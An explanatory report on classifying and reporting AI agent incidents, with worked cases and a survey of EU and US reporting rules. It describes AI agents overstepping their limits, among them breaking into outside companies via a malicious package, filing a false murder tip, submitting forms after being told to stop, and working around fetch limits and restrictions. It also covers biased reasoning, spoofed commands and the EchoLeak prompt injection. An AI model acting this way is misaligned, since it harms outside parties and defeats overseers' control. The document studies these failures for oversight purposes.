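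To avoid this, Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes and look for them in three places.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same wherever people use it, such as its training data, training method, system prompt and scaffolding. In May 2025 somebody modified the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, and it began to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. System factors can be harder to identify than this. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company's best explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but did harm in combination.

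Contextual factors belong to the particular task or setting. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-support agent that normally looks up a customer's past orders before giving advice. The agent itself hasn't changed, but when the order system limits the number of requests, it can't see the history and gives generic advice instead.

Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the task. Ezell and colleagues divide them into four functions that an agent performs in sequence, and illustrate them with a coding assistant that adds Stripe, a payment service, to a website:

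- **Observation:** it overlooks a payment route that already exists in the code and plans a duplicate.
- **Understanding:** it misunderstands what a subscription involves, so it never writes the code for recurring bills.
- **Decision-making:** it builds its own form for card details although Stripe's ready-made one carries less risk.
- **Action execution:** it writes the code without proper error handling.

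The word "cognitive" describes observable flaws in what the agent does. Ezell and colleagues don't assume that an agent has a human-like mind.

Most incidents will have a code from more than one of these groups. In their reading of EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the scaffolding failed to filter a malicious input (system), an attacker had placed a request in an inbox that Copilot could read (contextual), and Copilot either failed to tell the hidden command from a user's request or recognised it and complied anyway (cognitive). Public information doesn't show which cognitive error occurred, so a coder would have to leave that part open.

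### A rule for overlapping categories

Ezell and colleagues say that the reward function, the formula that scores an agent's behaviour during training, fits two categories. It is part of the system, but it also expresses the goal of a task, which belongs to the context. They advise choosing whichever category points to a fix. That may suit an investigation, but a shared database needs a stricter rule.

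Their own definition suggests a rule for coders. A feature is a system factor if it would have been the same had the agent been working on an unrelated task, and a contextual factor otherwise. Under this rule, the reward function is a system factor, even if the best remedy is to describe the task more clearly. The analyst can still record that remedy in a separate field.

For the rule to work, the form must also define "the system". Suppose the manager's company gives its purchasing agent standing instructions that don't mention spending limits. The model developer would count these instructions as part of the context, because other customers write different ones, while the company would count them as part of the agent it deployed. Either view is defensible, but mixing them would make the totals meaningless. The simplest choice is to define the system as everything the operator deployed as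 one agent, including its standing instructions.

Cognitive errors overlap differently, since one mistake tends to lead to another. In the chair run, the agent might have missed the label "place order" (observation), or read it and thought the button would show the total (understanding). It might have known the button would place an order and pressed it anyway (decision-making), or meant to press "cancel" and hit the wrong button (action execution). Because the four functions run in sequence, a coder could enter the earliest failure shown in the record, or "unknown" if the record doesn't show which function failed. A transcript with no reasoning between the page and the click would usually get "unknown".

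Rules like these may break down on real cases, so designers of a coding scheme need to measure agreement before relying on it.

### The Philadelphia tip as a completed form

The tip is a useful test because the event was simple and several parties have described it. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where police collect information about unsolved killings. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During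 Internal Tests*.

The form below uses the police statement and press accounts of Anthropic's report. "Empty" means the answer isn't in these sources, although Anthropic may have it.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 18 July 2026, 11:27 p.m. local time | CBS News |
| Detection | 28 September 2026, by Anthropic | CBS News |
| Means of detection | Empty | |
| Notification of police | 7 October 2026 | CBS News |
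| Model | Claude Haiku 4.5; settings empty | Anderson |
| Task | Generate and perform example tasks on random web pages | Anderson |
| Instructions | No logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases or destructive submissions; no ban on forms | The Pulse of NH |
| Tools | Empty, except that the agent could fill in web forms | |
| Permissions | Empty, except that the agent could reach live websites | |
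| Action | Sent a false tip, with the optional name and contact fields blank | Search Engine Journal |
| Limit crossed | Implicit limit; explicit limit doubtful | Coder's judgement |
| Effect | Tip marked as spam; it never reached the unit that vets tips | CBS News |
| Other forms sent by the same process | Empty | |
| Cause | Provisional: the model was writing example content | Search Engine Journal |
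| Response | Anthropic stopped the testing process | CBS News |

The three dates separate the delay in detection from the delay in reporting. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to notify the police. The police complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting", which combines the two periods, but detection accounted for almost all of the 81 days. Faster notification would have saved about a week, whereas a monitor that caught the submission at the time could have saved more than two months. A database with a single date field would lose this distinction, and might file a July event under October because the news appeared then.

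An incident report needs a separate notification entry for each recipient. The Business Times quotes a White House statement that Anthropic contacted the Super Intelligence Force, a new government unit, on 9 October, two days after it told the police. The company published its own report the same day.

#### Which limit did the model cross?

The instructions barred "anything destructive" but did not rule out submitting forms. One coder could argue that a false murder tip is destructive because it can waste investigators' time or point them towards an innocent person. Another could argue that the phrase meant things like deleting records. Both would probably agree that the model crossed an implicit limit, since nobody who asks for example tasks wants invented evidence sent to the police. The incident report should therefore quote the instruction and record the coder's interpretation separately,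 so that a reader who disagrees can recode the case without finding the source again.

#### Behaviour and cause need separate codes

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts its cases into four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, using URL shorteners to get around limits in a tool that fetches web pages, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have. The Philadelphia tip is a case of the last kind.

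These categories are easy to apply because the action is usually visible, but incidents in the same category can have different causes. Search Engine Journal describes two other cases of unwanted form submission. One appears to be the visa application case, which began when a practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In a separate evaluation, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission but submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. A clearer ban on submissions might have prevented the Philadelphia tip, but it would have done little to stop Haiku 4.5, which already had such an instruction and misjudged how the page worked.

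Anderson also quotes a broader explanation from Anthropic, that most of the behaviours are forms of "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. That seems to fit the failed practice copy, but it fits the Philadelphia tip poorly, because nothing in the published accounts suggests that anything was blocking the model. A coder who applied this label to every case would lose the exceptions that Anthropic's "most" allows for.

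Under the rule proposed above, the lack of guidance about forms is a system factor if Anthropic used the same instructions for every page, and the live tip form is a contextual factor. The cognitive code is less certain. The model made an error of understanding if it took the form for a harmless place to put sample text, or an error in decision-making if it understood that somebody would receive the tip and sent it anyway. Anthropic's reading of the transcript favours the first possibility. It said that Claude seemed to be creating example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but that further analysis might change this view.

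### Why a cause code must be open to revision

Anthropic had reason for that caution, because it had already reversed one diagnosis. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, described how its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Each model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look.

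Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to get into a security company's infrastructure. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

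Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" ("harness" is another word for scaffolding). It reasoned that the models had received false information about their surroundings and had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, this explanation is mainly contextual.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described another influence. Cyber evaluations push models to be persistent and creative in working around obstacles, and developers run them many thousands of times, so these evaluations are unusually likely to produce such behaviour.

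On 9 September Anthropic published a longer assessment, which also disclosed a fourth incident. It now found two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. These correspond roughly to errors of understanding and decision-making. For the three original incidents, the accounts changed as follows:

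| Model | Account in July | Account in September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Believed that the package registry was simulated | Disregarded strong evidence that it was real, and acted recklessly |
| Internal research model | Stopped when it realised that the target was real | Misread earlier evidence; its decision to stop may have been luck |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Knew that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise | Acted recklessly, since it almost never questioned that assumption |

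#### What the new analysis added

The most informative new method was resampling. Anthropic restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, sometimes after editing the evidence, and checked whether it acted differently. If Mythos 5 attacked because it wrongly believed it was in a simulation, stronger evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. Such edits made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but they didn't meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped.

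Resampling also changed the assessment of the other two models. The internal research model continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns, so a single transcript had made it look more careful than it was. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, which suggests that its fault is narrower than Mythos 5's and perhaps easier to correct.

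Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident one at a time, without the preceding events. These copies were much more likely to take the outputs as signs of a real system. The model was therefore able to interpret the evidence, but something about the long run had biased its interpretation. Its written reasoning supported this conclusion. Several times, when it came across such signs, the model had remarked that its plan would work whether the internet was real or fake.

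Other evidence was weaker. When questioned afterwards, Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers and acknowledged possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its replies. Studies of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

Resampling is more persuasive than the questioning because it tests what the model does, whereas the model's answers are only more self-reports. It doesn't wholly refute the July account, though. Unambiguous evidence did stop Mythos 5, so its belief about the environment had some influence on its behaviour. Anthropic also still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the evaluations had been isolated from the internet as intended, so the misconfiguration remains a cause. The mistake in July was to assume that either the operational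 failure or the alignment failure had to outrank the other, although the company did concede that the line between them was not perfectly sharp. A report form that accepts several causes would not have required choosing between them.

#### Why the July report relied on the models' statements

Anthropic explained that it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It began its review on 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day and published a week after starting. The most readily available evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In September the company wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

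Speed explains why the company hadn't yet run the experiments, but not why it wrote so confidently. The July report already contained grounds for doubt. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. According to the report, a human participant would probably have realized from the lengths the model went to that this was no longer just an evaluation. A careful coder could have recorded "model states that the environment is simulated" as a fact without assigning a cause.

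The developer also had a conflict of interest, because a company that codes its own incidents has reason to prefer a configuration error, which it can fix quickly, to a fault in a model that it sells. There is no evidence that this influenced the July report, and the company published the less flattering diagnosis six weeks later. But it made that diagnosis itself too. It found no single root cause in the models' training, so the system factor behind the biased reasoning is still unknown. METR, the independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, and may well change the codes again.

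A reporting form should record the date of each cause code, who assigned it and the evidence for it, and should never overwrite an old code. Three incidents that would have been entered as operational failures in August would have appeared as misaligned behaviour in October. If the database kept only the latest code, readers could mistake this change of diagnosis for a change in how agents behave.

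The Philadelphia entry needs the same treatment, because its recorded cause was also inferred from the transcript. Anthropic could test that inference by restarting Haiku 4.5 from the point where it opened the page and adding a plain notice that detectives read every submission. If the model still sent the tip, "example content" would no longer adequately explain its behavior.

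## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast

A company usually doesn't have to send its incident forms to anyone outside the company. No law would require the office manager's employer to report the forty unwanted chairs, for example. The laws that require reports cover a small group of companies and mostly apply only after grave harm. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent agent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers' own disclosures.

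### The duties in the EU and three US states

The main reporting duties come from the EU's AI Act, a voluntary code of practice that accompanies it, and laws in California, New York and Illinois. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) is the source for the New York and Illinois deadlines and for the comparison of those two states with California.

| Rule | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | In effect |
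|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Providers of high-risk systems | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | 15 days after awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
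| AI Act, Article 55 | "Serious incidents", which the Act defines by the same harms | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025; Commission can enforce from 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Developers that sign | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other harms | Voluntary; published July 2025 |
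| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | Frontier developers | State Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public authority if the danger is imminent | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially California's definition | Frontier developers | New York State, through a new office in its Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
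| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially California's definition | Frontier developers | State authorities | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |

A high-risk system is, broadly, one used in a listed sensitive field, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure, or as a safety component in certain regulated products. Article 55 instead covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, however their customers use the models.

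The two dates in the first row come from the Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amending law that postponed the high-risk duties. Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so in practice its duties should begin on the same dates, even though it is in a different chapter of the Act from the rules that define those systems.

The 15 days under SB 53 begin when the developer discovers the incident, and the Code's deadlines begin when the developer learns that its model was involved. A developer that monitors its agents badly can therefore report long after an incident without missing a deadline. Even if the false Philadelphia tip had been a reportable incident, the 72 days that Anthropic took to notice it would not have counted toward the deadline.

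The EU rules make early reporting easier by separating the first notice from the full account. Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete initial report and complete it later. The Code asks for updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A developer whose agent entered somebody's server can therefore report the incident before the developer knows why it happened.

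### Testing the triggers on the Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face seems like an obvious case for mandatory reporting, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company. Yet California officials said that it did not meet the state's threshold, as GovAI reports. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
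- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The attack injured nobody and caused far less damage than that, so it was not one of the first three kinds.

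The fourth is harder to dismiss because it requires no injury. Some of the agents had spoofed commands in their transcripts, and the evaluation was designed to test hacking, not deception. The officials' reading that this did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk is defensible, because the known spoofs were only small tests. But the phrase is vague enough that another official could have decided otherwise after seeing what else the agents did.

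New York and Illinois would probably reach the same result, because they use essentially the same definition. Their 72-hour deadline is much stricter than California's 15 days, but it applies only to events that meet the definition. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition.

#### The EU's answer

Article 73 would not have covered the attack even if it had been in force, because OpenAI was running an internal evaluation and had not put a high-risk system on the market. Article 55 is more relevant, but Fischer and Presta note that the attack arguably caused none of the harms it lists. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but only in non-binding guidance.

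The Code of Practice is clearer for the companies that signed it, including OpenAI. It lists serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable and allows five days for the first report. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, so on this reading the report was due by 25 July. The alert of 27 June about agents scanning OpenAI's own network would not have started the five-day period, since nobody had yet broken into Hugging Face.

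OpenAI notified the AI Office of the attack. According to Fischer and Presta, the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only on 2 August, after the attack, which may further complicate the case. GovAI adds that EU law does not require an outside investigation of an incident or oblige developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

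#### US federal law

No federal law specifically targets incidents like this one. A CNA explainer published on 16 September describes more general rules. Publicly listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but OpenAI was privately held. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, as do some federal laws in industries such as healthcare and finance. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if there is no data breach, effect on investors or harm to consumers.

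Congress has not decided what counts as an incident, who should investigate one or how long that should take, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *Scoop* also reports that the final copy of the Trump administration's AI framework contained no process for public incident reporting. One bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. It would be much more likely than the state laws to cover the Hugging Face attack.

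### The ten federal practices

The voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 go further than any of these laws. They cover control incidents, which need not harm anyone. National Law Review groups the ten practices into five stages:

| Stage | Practices | What they contribute to a report |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and organisational readiness | Channels through which outsiders can report a problem; severity scores; outside auditors |
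| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and securing the monitors | A written scope for each agent, against which to judge its actions |
| Respond | 5. Keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Shutting down unwanted activity | Saved model weights, time-stamped logs and rejected tool calls |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before a restart | A report on what happened and a record of the remaining risk |
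| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | The notices themselves |

Under Practice 8, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if the agent used those systems only to reach another target. For example, if an agent broke into a small company's server on its way to a bank, the developer should notify the small company too. Developers should also give the affected organisations' responders the relevant timelines and transcripts. This is an important addition to the EU and state duties in the earlier table, which require reports to public authorities.

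Under practice 9 of the voluntary incident practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA, developers should first meet their legal duties, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. They should then voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA, explaining the agent's unsanctioned actions and not just listing the systems it compromised. Under practice 10, developers should tell the public where appropriate and "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

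In TechRadar, the co-founder of Mitiga objects that the document is written for the laboratories. By his count, about half of the roughly 30 disclosed incidents affected an outside party, and none of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time. Practice 8 partly addresses this objection by giving those organisations a claim to information. However, it depends on the developer's goodwill and gives no guidance on what to do with a transcript.

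Although the practices are voluntary, National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A company that ignored practice 8 might then have to explain its decision in court.

### The White House demand and what followed

The White House had taken a harder line a week earlier. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had set up five days before, told AI developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. It called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays accounts by Axios and Anadolu Agency, reports that the government had not said how it would monitor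 compliance or punish a company that refused.

The demand also lacked most of what a reporting rule needs. "Immediately" could mean immediately after the event, its discovery or the end of an investigation. "Incidents involving their models" could include every jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to bypass its restrictions. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that on 17 October the Force was still considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that the statement of 9 October had not created a settled legal duty.

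The Force first met formally a few days after making the demand. According to Hoefer, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing a process for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The Force has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president, so they should arrive around February 2027.

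On 4 November Michael promised that "in the next week or two" the Force would set out all the laws and regulations that apply to AI laboratories. He said that without a framework to build public confidence, "535 legislators" might write a rule that could kill the industry, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. A list of existing laws would be useful, but it wouldn't close the gaps that the Hugging Face attack exposed.

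Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill on AI safety. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the largest developers would have to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report certain imminent risks to the same department. The duty on evaluators addresses a weakness in the state laws, which make the developer responsible for reporting even when another organisation runs the test. Google's Gemini, for example, broke into three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. The bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting, so its value would depend heavily on how it defined a major incident.

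### The Medicare portal and the cost of waiting

One of OpenAI's agents breached a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before it told the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. According to TechRadar, the notice came 84 days after the breach. If OpenAI waited about 30 days, it had taken roughly 54 days to discover the breach.

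OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. A deadline could have forced it to share them sooner. The table compares the actual notice with what would have happened under two deadlines, both counted from discovery. It again assumes that the portal's operator keeps logs for 90 days.

| Rule | Day of notice, counted from the breach | Days left before the oldest relevant logs expire |
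|---|---|---|
| What happened | 84 | 6 |
| 15 days after discovery | About 69 | About 21 |
| 72 hours after discovery | About 57 | About 33 |

A 72-hour deadline would have given the operator about a month to save its logs, instead of less than a week. But most of the delay would have remained, because no reporting deadline can shorten the 54 days before anybody at OpenAI noticed.

Who receives the report also matters. If the breach had counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, not the operator of the Australian portal. Practice 8 of the federal guidance addresses this gap, but the agencies published it after the breach. The use of a general inbox suggests that a developer may also not know whom to contact. Registers of emergency contacts would help, as would the channels for inbound reports that the practices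 recommend, if government agencies and ordinary companies set them up too.

### How wide the duty should be

GovAI recommends expanding the existing laws so that mandatory reporting includes near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something, and rules on what data developers must keep. Developers would have to plan fixes, and somebody would check that they had made the fixes and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. GovAI would also test "safe harbours", which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly.

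There are strong reasons for reporting laws to cover internal use. The Hugging Face attack came from an internal evaluation, and so did Anthropic's break-ins at three other organisations. A law that covered only released products would miss unreleased models, which developers understand least and often run with fewer safeguards.

Near misses are a harder case. Hoefer argues that they can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows what failed once. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies of reporting in safety-critical industries, includes near misses in its working definition of an incident. Under such a definition, the Medicare breach and the Hugging Face attack would both offer valuable lessons, even though neither caused any of the injuries that most of the state triggers require.

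#### Volume

A duty to report every near miss could leave the receiving agency with more reports than it can review. If each of the 96 Hugging Face transcripts with spoofed commands counted as a near miss, that one evaluation would have produced 96 reports about the same trick. A company trying to avoid a fine might send thousands more about agents that tried and failed to open a forbidden file.

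This objection applies only to reporting each near miss separately. A developer could report harm to outsiders within days and send a monthly summary of near misses, grouped by the control that failed. In the summary, the developer would report that 96 agents had spoofed commands and attach three or four examples. The agency would lose some detail, but it could request the underlying logs if the pattern looked worrying.

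#### Time and liability

The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI developers, presented the industry's case in slides at a NIST workshop in May 2026. It asks governments to define reportable incidents precisely and to avoid deadlines too short for thorough analysis. It also warns against rules under which sharing information accidentally triggers a formal duty to report, and against treating a reporting mandate as a substitute for the ability to respond to incidents.

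Precise definitions would help everyone, and Anthropic changed its diagnosis between July and September, which supports the concern about rushed analysis. But the basic facts, such as which model entered whose systems, were available in July. This supports a short deadline for facts and a longer one for causes, as in the EU Code, more than waiting to report both.

Liability is a stronger reason for companies to resist reporting, because they have reason to worry that their own reports will supply proof of intent. The law on who is responsible for an agent's break-in is unsettled. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US computer crime law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to show when an AI system acted by itself. According to CNA, prosecutors could still argue that the developer recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct. Jay Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence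 Force, has told developers whose products hack websites that "you are responsible".

That worry can affect the record before anyone sends it. National Law Review notes that the federal practices do not address legal privilege, which protects certain communications with lawyers from disclosure in court. It advises companies to conduct investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve that protection. The advice is ordinary, but it encourages companies to put their frankest analysis in the documents that outsiders are least likely to see.

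#### Confidentiality

A detailed report could reveal trade secrets or show people how to repeat an attack. Governments can reduce these risks by limiting who can read it. For example, SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports from California's public records law. But other developers can't learn from a report that stays in one state office, so somebody has to write a version they can use.

Developers have a private channel for sharing some of this information. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. An agent that goes beyond its task and files visa applications fits none of these categories well, because no attacker has exploited a flaw, the model is not under threat,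 and the ability to fill in a form is hardly dangerous. The Institute also found that details of how the agreement works in practice were unclear.

### Incidents with several systems or many small steps

Even a broad reporting duty can miss an incident if the form is designed for one faulty system and one moment of failure. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) makes this criticism of the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and pushed up prices although nobody had programmed them to coordinate. No single company's algorithm had malfunctioned, so it is hard to say which company should have reported the incident.

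They also discuss a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked attacker divided the work into tasks that each looked innocent and gave them to Claude without the full context. They argue that the attack would not clearly be reportable under the draft, because the harm came from the tasks together and not from any one event. The draft also gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report, although an outsider may be the first to see a pattern across several companies.

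The criticism of the guidance is persuasive, but the Act itself is less rigid. Its definition covers an incident that "directly or indirectly" leads to a listed harm, which allows for a chain of events and for more than one cause. Even with better guidance on interacting systems, the fuel example might fall outside Article 73, because higher prices are not obviously serious harm to property.

The Hugging Face attack involved many agents and many steps, but attribution was manageable because all the agents belonged to OpenAI. If half of them had belonged to Google, each company might have filed a report about a few hundred agents behaving oddly, and neither report would have described the attack. A shared incident number that either company could add to its report would let an authority link the two reports. The Omnibus delay gives the Commission time to introduce one.

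### Voluntary reports and safe harbours

Other industries have long combined mandatory and voluntary reporting. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a 2024 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviews incident reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. It finds that healthcare's reliance on voluntary reports led to missing incidents and data that could not be compared. In cybersecurity, the US government moved from voluntary standards towards mandates in selected areas. CSET recommends mandatory reports for defined incidents, voluntary reports for other incidents, and a simple way for the public to report. It also recommends an independent agency to investigate significant cases.

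The best-known evidence for voluntary reporting comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to TWA's pilots.

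The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, began a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details and publishes the lessons. The FAA waives penalties for a pilot who reports within ten days, provided that the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and that the pilot had committed no other violation in the previous five years. The programme has collected more than two million reports.

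The aviation scheme's protection is deliberately narrow. An airline must still notify investigators of an accident, and a pilot who breaks a rule on purpose gets no waiver. A similar scheme for AI could protect a company that reported an agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment, but not one that reported a break-in three months late.

There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing the name from an aviation report usually hides the pilot's identity. But only a few companies train the most capable agents, so a report about 1,200 agents using a package store as a message board would identify OpenAI to anyone in the industry, even without its name. Aviation's scheme might therefore suit individual engineers better than companies. Like a pilot, an engineer may see a near miss that their employer would prefer to keep quiet, and could lose their career by reporting it.

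IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests two incentives for companies to report incidents. One is a legal safe harbour that protects them from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. The other works like a bond, which developers pay before joining a voluntary scheme and get back in stages if they take part in good faith. The bond doesn't excuse anybody from liability, but somebody must judge whether a company has acted in good faith, which is difficult when the worst breach is hiding an incident that nobody outside the company knows about.

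The Trump administration may be moving towards the first approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's site, says that the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. If that is accurate, companies would have one less reason to stay silent. A breached company could still sue, because an agency's promise binds only the agency, and a developer's lawyers would still want to read every report before it was sent.

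## How agreement between coders is measured, and what it has been found to be

Totals of incidents by category mean little unless another person would have sorted the reports in much the same way. Researchers test this by having two or more coders code the same cases separately, then comparing their codes.

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases to which both coders give the same code. It is easy to understand, but it does not account for agreement by chance. Two coders who chose between "incident" and "no incident" by tossing coins would agree about half the time.

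Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the coders would match if each assigned codes at random but used every code as often as they actually did. If two coders match on 80 per cent of cases and would match on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

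### Why rare incidents make the measures diverge

Suppose two raters read 1,000 transcripts and flag those that contain an incident:

| | Rater B flags | Rater B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater A passes | 5 | 985 | 990 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The raters match on 990 of the 1,000 transcripts, so percent agreement is 99 per cent. But each rater passes 99 per cent of the transcripts, so they would usually match even if each flagged 1 per cent at random. By chance, both would flag 0.01 × 0.01 of the transcripts and both would pass 0.99 × 0.99, which gives an expected agreement of 0.9802. Kappa is therefore (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.49.

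Agreement on positives is twice the number of transcripts that both raters flagged, divided by the total number of flags from the two raters. Here it is (2 × 5) / (10 + 10), or 50 per cent, so when one rater flagged a transcript, there was an even chance that the other did too. The measure leaves out transcripts that neither rater flagged.

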